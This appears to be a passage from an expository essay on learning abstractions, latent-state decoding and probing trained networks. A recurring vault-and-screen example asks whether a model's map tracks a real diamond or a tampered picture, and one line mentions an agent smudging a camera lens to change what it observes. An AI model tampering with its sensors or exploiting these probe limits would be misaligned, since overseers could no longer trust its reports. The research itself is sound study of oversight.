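They also warn that if the designer duplicates a feature that always matters, each copy is irrelevant given the other, even though the pair together is relevant. In a vault whose screen was accurate throughout training, the diamond and its picture would be such a pair. The test would allow the designer to drop either one, and dropping the diamond would leave the screen map.

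### Choosing between proposed maps

Jiang and colleagues use data to choose between maps that an expert has proposed. In the basic case there are two maps, and the finer one splits some of the coarser one's groups. The algorithm solves the coarse model, then recalculates each action's value by looking one step ahead with the data grouped by the finer map. If any value changes by more than sampling error could plausibly explain, the algorithm chooses the finer map. Neither map has to be exactly right, and the limit on the loss is within a factor of order 1/(1−γ) of the limit for the better map.

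The part of the loss that comes from limited data, which favors coarse maps, is at most

[2R_max/(1−γ)³] × √(ln(2|C||A|/δ) / (2n)),

where |C| is the number of coarse states, δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and n is the number of samples for the coarse state and action with the fewest. Take γ = 0.9, R_max = 1, four actions and δ = 0.05, so that the highest possible return is 10. To keep this part of the loss below 1, n must be about 11.5 million with two coarse states and 24 million with 1,000. The total is at least 92 million samples in one case and 96 billion in the other. Real problems usually need far fewer, but the advantage of having few groups is clear.

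In the vault, neither the diamond map nor the screen map refines the other, so the test can't compare them directly. It can compare either one with the full four-state map, using the rewards in the data. If those rewards came from looking at the screen, the screen map would very probably pass.

### Learning through a map that is only roughly right

Jiang and colleagues assume independent samples, which an agent may not get if it learns while it acts and records only coarse states. *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Starre, Loog and Oliehoek, 2022) shows this with an example that has four states and one action. States 1 and 2 map to the coarse state A, state 3 maps to B, and state 4 maps to C. State 1 leads to B with probability 0.6 and to C with probability 0.4. State 2 leads to B with probability 0.4 and to C with probability 0.6. B always leads to state 1, and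 C always leads to state 2.

Starting from state 1, the first move out of A goes to B with probability 0.6. The second goes to B with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If the two moves were independent, both would go to B with probability 0.6 × 0.52 = 0.312. The actual probability is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, because a first move to B brings the agent back to state 1. Most proofs that an agent will learn an accurate model assume independent samples, so they don't apply here.

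The repair replaces independence with a weaker property. Given everything that happened earlier, each sample is still correct on average for the ground state that the agent was really in. Sequences of errors with this property are called martingale differences, and a standard inequality limits how far their sum can drift. Starre and colleagues use it to prove that, after n samples of an action in a coarse state, the total error in the estimated probabilities exceeds ε with probability at most

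2^|C| × e^(−nε²/8).

With two coarse states, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, this requires about 3,500 samples, compared with about 740 under the usual inequality for independent samples. R-MAX, which explores by assuming that untried actions give the highest reward, still provably learns in a number of steps polynomial in the number of coarse states. Its return falls short by an amount that grows with the differences between grouped states.

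The estimate converges to an average over the ground states that the agent visited, so it can be wrong for the others. In the vault with a guard, suppose the guard is awake when the agent starts learning with the diamond map and stays awake throughout training. The agent can wait a thousand times without losing the diamond, so it learns that waiting is safe. That estimate is accurate for what the agent has seen, but in another vault, where the guard is asleep, the first wait loses the diamond. The guarantee for R-MAX doesn't cover this case, because the two diamond states differ as much as possible in what waiting does, and the guarantee's allowance for such differences is larger than any reward the agent could earn.

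### Decoding hidden states

The setting closest to learning a map from scratch is the block Markov decision process, or block MDP. The agent receives rich observations, such as images, from a world with a small number of hidden "latent" states. Each latent state can produce many observations, but an observation can come from only one latent state, so a function called a decoder maps observations to latent states. The decoder is an abstraction map whose ground states are the observations, and the agent is not given it.

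In *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding*, Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2019) learn the decoder by having the agent act at random and training a function to guess from each new observation which state and action came before it. The best possible guess is a list of probabilities that depends only on the new latent state. Observations from the same latent state therefore get the same list, however different they look, and the algorithm can group them by their lists.

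Suppose an agent starts in (0,0), with an empty vault and a blank screen, and picks one of the original four actions at random. Assume its observations show the inside of the vault, along with a lot of irrelevant visual detail.

| State after one step | Wait | Restore | Neglect | Paint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1,1): diamond in vault and on screen | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1): empty vault, diamond on screen | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
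| (0,0): empty vault, none on screen | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

Each row gives the probabilities of the actions that could have led to that state. The rows differ, so the algorithm finds three groups without labels or a reward. It then plans a route to each group, explores from there and repeats the procedure for the next step. It never finds (1,0), because no route leads there.

If the observations show only the screen, (1,1) and (0,1) look the same, so the world isn't a block MDP. The best guess after a picture of a diamond is half "restore" and half "paint", so the method groups the two states together and finds the screen map.

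The guarantee needs several assumptions:

- Each observation comes from only one latent state.
- The set of functions that the algorithm searches includes one that gives the right list for every observation.
- The lists for any two latent states at the same step differ by at least some margin d.
- The agent can reach every latent state, the hardest with probability at least μ.

It also assumes that each episode starts in the same state, lasts H steps and lets the agent see which step it is on. Let M be the largest number of latent states at any step, K the number of actions and G the number of functions to search. If transitions are deterministic, d is always 2, and the number of episodes needed is of order M²K²H log G, ignoring smaller logarithmic factors. If transitions are random, the number is still polynomial in M, K, H and log G, but it also grows as d, μ or the permitted error in reaching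 each state gets smaller. In both cases, the number of episodes needed doesn't depend on how many different observations there are.

Du and colleagues tested this on a "combination lock" with three latent states at each step and four actions. Two actions keep the agent on a path to the reward, and the other two make the reward unreachable for the rest of the episode. With 50 steps, acting at random succeeds about once in 10¹⁵ tries. Ordinary Q-learning failed to solve locks of 15 steps or more within 100,000 episodes, even though it was given the latent states. The decoding method did far better, although it received only the state mixed with random bits.

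One successor, *Nearly Optimal Latent State Decoding in Block MDPs* (2022), studies how quickly a learner can estimate the decoder from data collected under a fixed policy, with no prior restriction on the possible functions. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that once the decoder is good, the problem becomes an ordinary one with few states, to which standard guarantees apply. Outside reinforcement learning, *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) proves that comparing sufficiently diverse classes of observations can identify hidden concepts without assumptions about their type.

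Irrelevant details are harmless in a block MDP if they change at random at every step. But if a room's wallpaper can be any of ten colours and stays the same from step to step, the colour becomes part of the latent state and multiplies the number of states by ten. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, remove such details by training in several environments and keeping only the features that influence the reward, directly or through other features. When balancing a pole on a cart, for example, the reward depends on position and angle, but the agent also needs their velocities to predict later rewards. Zhang and colleagues prove that these features give a bisimulation in every environment of the family. Like Dean and Givan's algorithm, the method therefore depends on a reward that a designer doesn't have while still looking for the map.

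### One label per group

Under Du and colleagues' guarantee, the learned groups correspond one to one with the true latent states, but the groups aren't labeled. The learned model might have groups 1, 2 and 3, with nothing to show which of them contains the diamond.

An optimist can reply that naming the groups is easy. If the concept people care about is a union of learned groups, every state in a group has the same correct label, so one correct label per group is enough. A combination lock with 50 steps has at most 150 latent states but about 3.4 × 10¹⁵ possible observations, so a designer would need at most 150 labels instead of quadrillions. The algorithm also learns how to reach each group, so it can produce examples for people to label. This is a strong reply to the worry about the number of possible maps, because the algorithm learns the groups from experience and people only have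 to name them.

Decoding errors are also less dangerous here than the single mislabelled state that ruined an agent's plan earlier. That agent could go to the mislabelled state and stay there. In a block MDP, the agent can aim for a latent state but can't choose which observation that state produces. If rewards are between 0 and 1 and the decoder misreads at most one in a million of each state's observations, the expected reward at each step is off by at most 0.000001, whatever the agent does. The loss over 100 steps is then at most 2 × 100 × 0.000001 = 0.0002. This protection disappears if the agent can affect the details of its observations, for example by smudging a camera lens.

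The argument fails if a group contains both states where the concept applies and states where it doesn't. A model that learned only to predict the screen puts (1,1) and (0,1) in one group. Someone who looks inside the vault in state (1,1) will correctly label that example "yes", and the map will then also assign "yes" to (0,1). More labels from the same group might reveal the conflict, but only if they include the unusual cases. If one example in a thousand comes from an empty vault, 1,000 random labels have about a 37% chance of missing all such examples. Once designers find the conflict, they have to split the group, which may require observations that the model never had to predict.

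It also fails if the labels reflect appearances, even when the groups are perfect. Suppose the model has learned all four vault states using "check", but people label each group by looking at the screen. They say "yes" to (1,1) and (0,1) and "no" to the other two, which gives exactly the screen map. More labels of the same kind would only confirm that map, just as they would confirm a reporter that had learned to imitate human answers.

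However, designers can use the learned transitions to get round this. According to the model, checking leads from (0,1) to (0,0), where the screen is accurate and people correctly say "no". If people know that checking never adds or removes a diamond, (0,1) must also be labelled "no". Likewise, (1,0) must have the same label as (1,1). Two reliable labels and one correct belief about an action are then enough to determine the diamond map. The designer still has to know which of the machine's actions is a real check, and that nothing has tampered with it.

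### Labelling objects

Real worlds have so many states that even one label per group could be too many. Labelling objects and their properties takes fewer labels. *Efficient Exploration and Discriminative World Model Learning with an Object-Centric Abstraction* (GX-Chen, Marino and Fergus, 2024) describes each coarse state as a list of items with attributes, such as a potion that is in the player's inventory. A coarse action names an item and the attribute it should have next. Ten items with three possible attributes each can form 59,049 states, but there are only 30 item-attribute pairs to recognise.

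A coarse action can also last for many steps of the ground model, which exact homomorphisms don't allow. The agent learns how likely each change is to succeed, explores without reward, and can later plan a route to any coarse state chosen as the goal. In crafting games and in MiniHack, a set of hard-to-explore dungeon games, it learned from less experience than strong methods without the abstraction.

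In the main experiments, GX-Chen and colleagues give the agent the map from raw observations to items, along with routines for changing the items' attributes. They then show that the agent can learn the routines by reinforcement learning if it has the map, and that it can learn the map from labelled examples. They leave learning the map without labels to future work.

People choose the items and attributes in this map, so nobody has to interpret unnamed groups. But the map is still a function of the raw observations. If the agent observes only the picture on the screen, a painted diamond and a real one produce the same input, so both get the same description, "diamond, in the vault".

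## What happens when researchers look for a known map inside a trained network?

In a board game or a simulation, researchers have a list of the true states. They can train a network on the game or simulation, look for a map from the network's activity to those states, and measure how often the map is right. Designers can't directly check a map for a model of the real world, because nobody has a list of the true states behind it.

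### Othello boards

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network to predict a legal next move in Othello, a game played with black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line, and trapped discs change colour. The network received only the list of squares played so far, not the board or the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

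The researchers then trained probes to read from the network's activity whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong in every layer, not much better than the roughly 27% they got wrong on a network with random weights. Non-linear probes got as few as 1.7% wrong on the trained network, but about 26% on the random one. A flexible map can do the computing itself, as the alignment maps fitted to untrained language models did. These probes failed on the random network, so training must have produced something in the network's activity that they could read.

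A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simple map by describing the board differently. They labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, linear probes classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75% with the labels "black" and "white".

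Given whose turn it is, the two descriptions contain the same information. But a disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's turn, so no linear map can separate black from white. Similarly, no linear map could recover the picture on the screen from a network that stored whether the diamond is there and whether the screen is accurate.

The rules of Othello give a reason to label discs "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white. The legal moves, now and later, depend on which discs belong to the player about to move, whatever their colour. A theory that groups positions by what they predict would therefore lead to this description. But people naturally describe a board by its colours, and a designer who tried only linear maps to black and white would have concluded that the network had no good map.

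Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network used the information the probes read. They pushed its activity in the "mine" or "yours" direction to flip one disc, then compared its top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 without the edit to 0.10 with it.

The board map doesn't explain everything the network does. In the second half of a game, the network's legal moves were often correct at an earlier layer than its full board map. Most empty squares may be legal moves by then, so a shortcut could work. Editing the board map still changed the predictions in these positions, which suggests that the network uses both the map and a shortcut.

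Later work supports the main finding. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that the linear map works even in a one-layer network. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tested seven model families, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and claims to find more direct evidence of a learned board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account, in which the network first updates its board and then computes the legal moves from it, but the endgame results mean this account is only partly right.

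### A shape predicted in advance

In the Othello work, researchers had to guess which description of the board to look for. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues used theory to derive a description before they looked for it inside the network.

Their training data came from hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states at random and output a symbol at each move. A simple example outputs 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats. Someone who starts watching partway through doesn't know where the cycle has got to. The best they can do is keep a probability for each hidden state, and this list of probabilities is called a belief state. Write η for the current belief, as a row of probabilities, and T⁽ˣ⁾ for the table of probabilities of outputting x while moving from one given state to another. After seeing x,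 the new belief is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾).

The table shows three beliefs for the example. The middle columns give the probability that the next digit will be the fixed 0, the fixed 1 or the random digit.

| Digits seen | Fixed 0 | Fixed 1 | Random | Chance that the next digit is 0 | Chance that the one after is 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
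| 1, then 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0, then 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

All three beliefs give the same prediction for the next digit but different predictions for the one after. A network trained only to predict the next digit must still distinguish them to predict later digits well. In computational mechanics, the theory behind this, two histories belong to the same group only if they give the same probabilities for the entire future. If we treat each new symbol as an action, these groups satisfy the transition condition, because a given belief and symbol always lead to the same next belief.

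With three hidden states, a belief consists of three probabilities and can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. The update rule determines which points can occur, and for a process called Mess3 they form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer network on Mess3, then used linear regression to predict the three probabilities from the 64 numbers that describe the network's last-layer activity. The predictions reproduced the fractal. The pattern became clearer during training and appeared in data that the researchers hadn't used for the fit. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the predictions collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

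Mess3 can't show whether the network keeps more than its next prediction, because the probabilities of the next symbol determine each belief. The researchers therefore also used a process that outputs two random digits and then a third digit, which is 1 if the first two differ. Many of its 36 beliefs give the same next prediction. Distances between patterns of activity closely matched distances between beliefs, with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect fit), but R² was only 0.31 for distances between next predictions. The whole pattern appeared only when the researchers combined all the layers.

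The theory was useful here because it specified a complicated shape that researchers probably wouldn't have looked for otherwise. But the researchers had written the hidden processes themselves, so they could calculate the right belief for every input and fit the regression to it. The processes were also tiny, with three to five hidden states. And the theory doesn't guarantee a linear map, since a hand-built network can predict the second process perfectly without representing its beliefs linearly.

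In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) used text closer to ordinary language. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while an added signal pushed its activity in one of eight directions. At each token (a word or part of a word), the signal kept its direction with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to a neighbouring direction on a ring. A new network then learned from the text alone.

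An ideal observer, who knew the ring and could run the model that wrote the text, identified the current direction 76% of the time. A linear probe on the new network identified it 58% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The probe matched the ideal observer's beliefs with an R² of 0.49. However, a control network trained on text from a signal that jumped at random between all eight directions reached 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the score therefore comes from recognising the current direction, and only a little from having learned the ring.

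Jerpelea also averaged the network's activity for each direction and found that the eight averages formed a ring. This was partly an artefact, because just after a switch the activity still reflects the previous direction. That direction is always a neighbour, so neighbouring averages move closer together. When Jerpelea used only text from before the first switch, the obvious ring disappeared, but a fainter one remained. In it, the true order of the directions fitted a circle better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. That circle explained 38% of the variation between the averages, so someone who didn't know about the ring could easily have missed it.

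### Different routes to the same corner

Even when a probe can read the true state from a network, the network's predictions may not depend on that state in the right way. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested this with the Myhill–Nerode theorem. For worlds with finitely many states and fixed rules, the theorem implies that two sequences lead to the same state exactly when the same continuations are possible after both.

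Checking only whether the predicted next step is valid can be very misleading. Suppose two players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. A program that picks a column at random uses no information about the board, but if the columns are 1,000 discs high, its predictions are valid in more than 99% of states because columns are rarely full.

The researchers' compression test uses two sequences that lead to the same state. It samples continuations from the network after one sequence, then checks that every step also has a probability above 1% after the other. Their distinction test uses sequences that lead to different states and checks whether the network identifies continuations that are valid after only one of them. Recall is the share of the true differences that the network identifies, and precision is the share of the differences it identifies that are real.

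Researchers trained networks on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections. The training routes were shortest paths, shortest paths with simulated traffic, or random walks.

| Training routes | Next turn is valid | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
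| Paths with traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three networks did excellently on the usual measures, and a linear probe could nearly always recover the best one's position on the map. But even that network failed the compression test half the time.

The compression test is strict because one bad step in any of 30 sampled continuations counts as a failure. If each continuation has 30 turns and the network gets one turn in a thousand wrong at random, it would fail about 59% of the time. A network with an almost perfect map of the city could therefore score 0.50 because of rare errors.

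Two further results suggest the errors are more serious than that. The researchers reconstructed the street map implied by each network's routes and found streets that ran in impossible directions and would have to pass over other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one. They also forced detours, sometimes replacing the next turn with the valid turn the network rated least likely. With detours at 1% of turns, the network trained on shortest paths completed 66% of its routes, down from 99%. With detours at 10% of turns, it completed 6%. The network trained on random walks was much less affected.

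To reward an agent for being at a particular corner, a designer needs only the agent's location, which a probe could read on ordinary routes. But if the agent plans with the network's predictions, those predictions need to depend on its current location and destination, not on how it got there.

In Othello, the network trained on random games clearly passed, scoring 0.98 for compression and at least 0.99 on both distinction measures. A network trained on about 112,000 championship games clearly failed, scoring 0.00 for compression, although about 95% of its top predictions were legal. The random games included many positions that experts avoid, and there were also far more of them, so either the variety or the amount of data may explain the difference. In the vault example, a model that had rarely seen anyone paint the screen could have a similar weakness.

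Vafa and colleagues also gave language models puzzles about where three people were sitting. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues determined all the seats. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave inconsistent answers about which further clues could be true, and it scored 0.21 for compression. The best model scored 0.53. These models are far out of date, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

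### Planets without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked what a network relies on when it learns something new. They fine-tuned networks (trained them a little further) on small sets of invented data in which the answer depends only on the true state, then looked at how each network answered the remaining inputs. A network that has learned the state should give the same answer to two inputs with the same state.

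Their main example was a network trained on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict the positions of planets. Its predictions were extremely accurate, with an R² above 0.9999. In Newton's theory, the state consists of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. When the researchers fine-tuned the network on functions of this state, it often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

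They also fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, and used a program to search for a formula that described its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't involve distance. The program found the correct law every time for a comparison model that received the true state.

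The same kind of test gave poor results for Othello. A network trained on moves scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, about the same as an untrained network (0.71). It did worse than the untrained network at telling different boards apart. The trained networks tended to group boards with the same legal next moves. This grouping fails the transition condition, because two boards can have the same legal moves now and different ones a move later.

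These results are compatible with the accurate Othello probes because a probe shows what someone can read from a network's activity, while fine-tuning shows what the network uses when it learns a new task. Vafa and colleagues point out that if someone can read several maps from the same activity, an ordinary probe can't show which one the network uses.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the orbit failure to how the network received its data. The original study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an unrelated starting code, so the network had to learn which bins were close together, and it never learned this well. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise to the inputs during training, which stopped small errors from building up.

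They then varied how many past positions the network could see. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the size and shape of the elliptical orbit almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, the probes recovered the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9).

A little algebra explains why two positions favour the force. If p₁ and p₂ are the last two positions and Δt is the time between observations, the next position is approximately

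2p₂ − p₁ + (acceleration × Δt²).

The network already has p₁ and p₂, so it only needs to compute the acceleration, which for a given planet is proportional to the force. With a long record, it can instead fit an ellipse and continue the curve, as Kepler might have done. Fitting an ellipse gives better long-range predictions because it is less sensitive to noise.

Someone who looked only for forces might therefore conclude that a network had no coherent model when it had a good one based on ellipses. The new study only partly answers the old one, because it used simpler data and relied on probes. We don't know whether its networks would pass the fine-tuning test. Liu and colleagues also note that probing requires researchers to know in advance what to look for.

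### Larger models and ordinary language

Nobody can list the true states behind a frontier language model's training data, but researchers can prompt a model with data from a small process whose states are known. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this with six open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They gave each model a sequence of 20,000 letters, such as "F Q V F Q...", generated by a hidden Markov model. They used 40 such processes and designed 30 of them for the study, so the language models are unlikely to have seen those 30 before.

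The researchers calculated the correct belief at each position and fitted linear probes to predict it from the models' activity. At the best layer, R² was between 0.83 and 0.99 on positions they hadn't used for the fit. Probes fitted to shuffled or random beliefs did very badly. For two of the four families of processes, the activity contained more information about the belief than the correct next-letter probabilities did.

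Balcells and colleagues then replaced the belief in a model's activity with a different one. The model's predictions moved towards those the new belief implied, often with about the same accuracy as its normal predictions. But part of each belief is the next-letter prediction, and changing that part alone might explain the effect. The researchers could also change the rest of the belief, but they don't know whether the rest influences later predictions.

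This is good evidence that general-purpose language models form belief states without special training. It still falls far short of recovering "diamond" in a frontier model. The largest of the six models had about nine billion parameters, the processes had only a few hidden states, and the probes learned from the correct beliefs. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) also specifies a process, calculates its beliefs exactly and checks whether a network learns them. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studies how language models represent their beliefs about numbers, and leaves ordinary language to future work.

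Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for belief states in Gemma-2-9B using ordinary text, where the true belief states are unknown. Levinson grouped 16,384 of the model's features and found 13 candidate groups whose combined activity filled a triangle or a similar shape with more corners, as beliefs would. Such a shape can also arise when separate features cover different parts of it, so Levinson checked whether position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did. Five of the 13 candidates passed at least one version of this check, and none of three randomly assembled groups did.

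Only one candidate also did well when Levinson pushed the model's activity towards the candidate's corners and checked whether the text changed as expected. It seemed to track whether a text was in the first, second or third person, though one of its three corners had no clear meaning. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary and says that confirming it would require labelled test data that don't yet exist. Researchers could use the theory to decide what kind of shape to look for, but not to work out what the corners meant.

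Another option is to compare two networks without first describing what either one does. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks work in the same way by making variants of each and comparing their internal activity. They checked the method on 600 small networks built to solve one task in six known ways, and it could tell the six apart. If it worked at scale, researchers could study a small model and apply what they learned to a larger one. The largest model Sun and Toneva have tested so far has about 2.8 billion parameters. Because the method compares how networks solve a chosen task, a designer would still have to find a task that depends on the diamond and not the picture.

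Even a map that researchers have checked in one setting can fail in another. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, study how well a probe transfers when the direction that represents a concept changes with the context. In their example, a probe learns to tell squares from circles using only red shapes, and they then test it on blue ones. If α is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, the error is approximately

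Φ(−dα),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and d measures how well separated the blue squares and circles are. With d = 3, the probe makes about 0.1% errors if the directions are the same (α = 1), 7% if they are 60 degrees apart (α = 0.5), and 50% if they are at right angles (α = 0). The formula assumes that someone has already set the right threshold for blue shapes. For a diamond probe, the red shapes might be vaults with accurate screens and the blue ones vaults where someone has tampered with the screen. A designer who can label only the vaults with accurate screens can't measure the angle.
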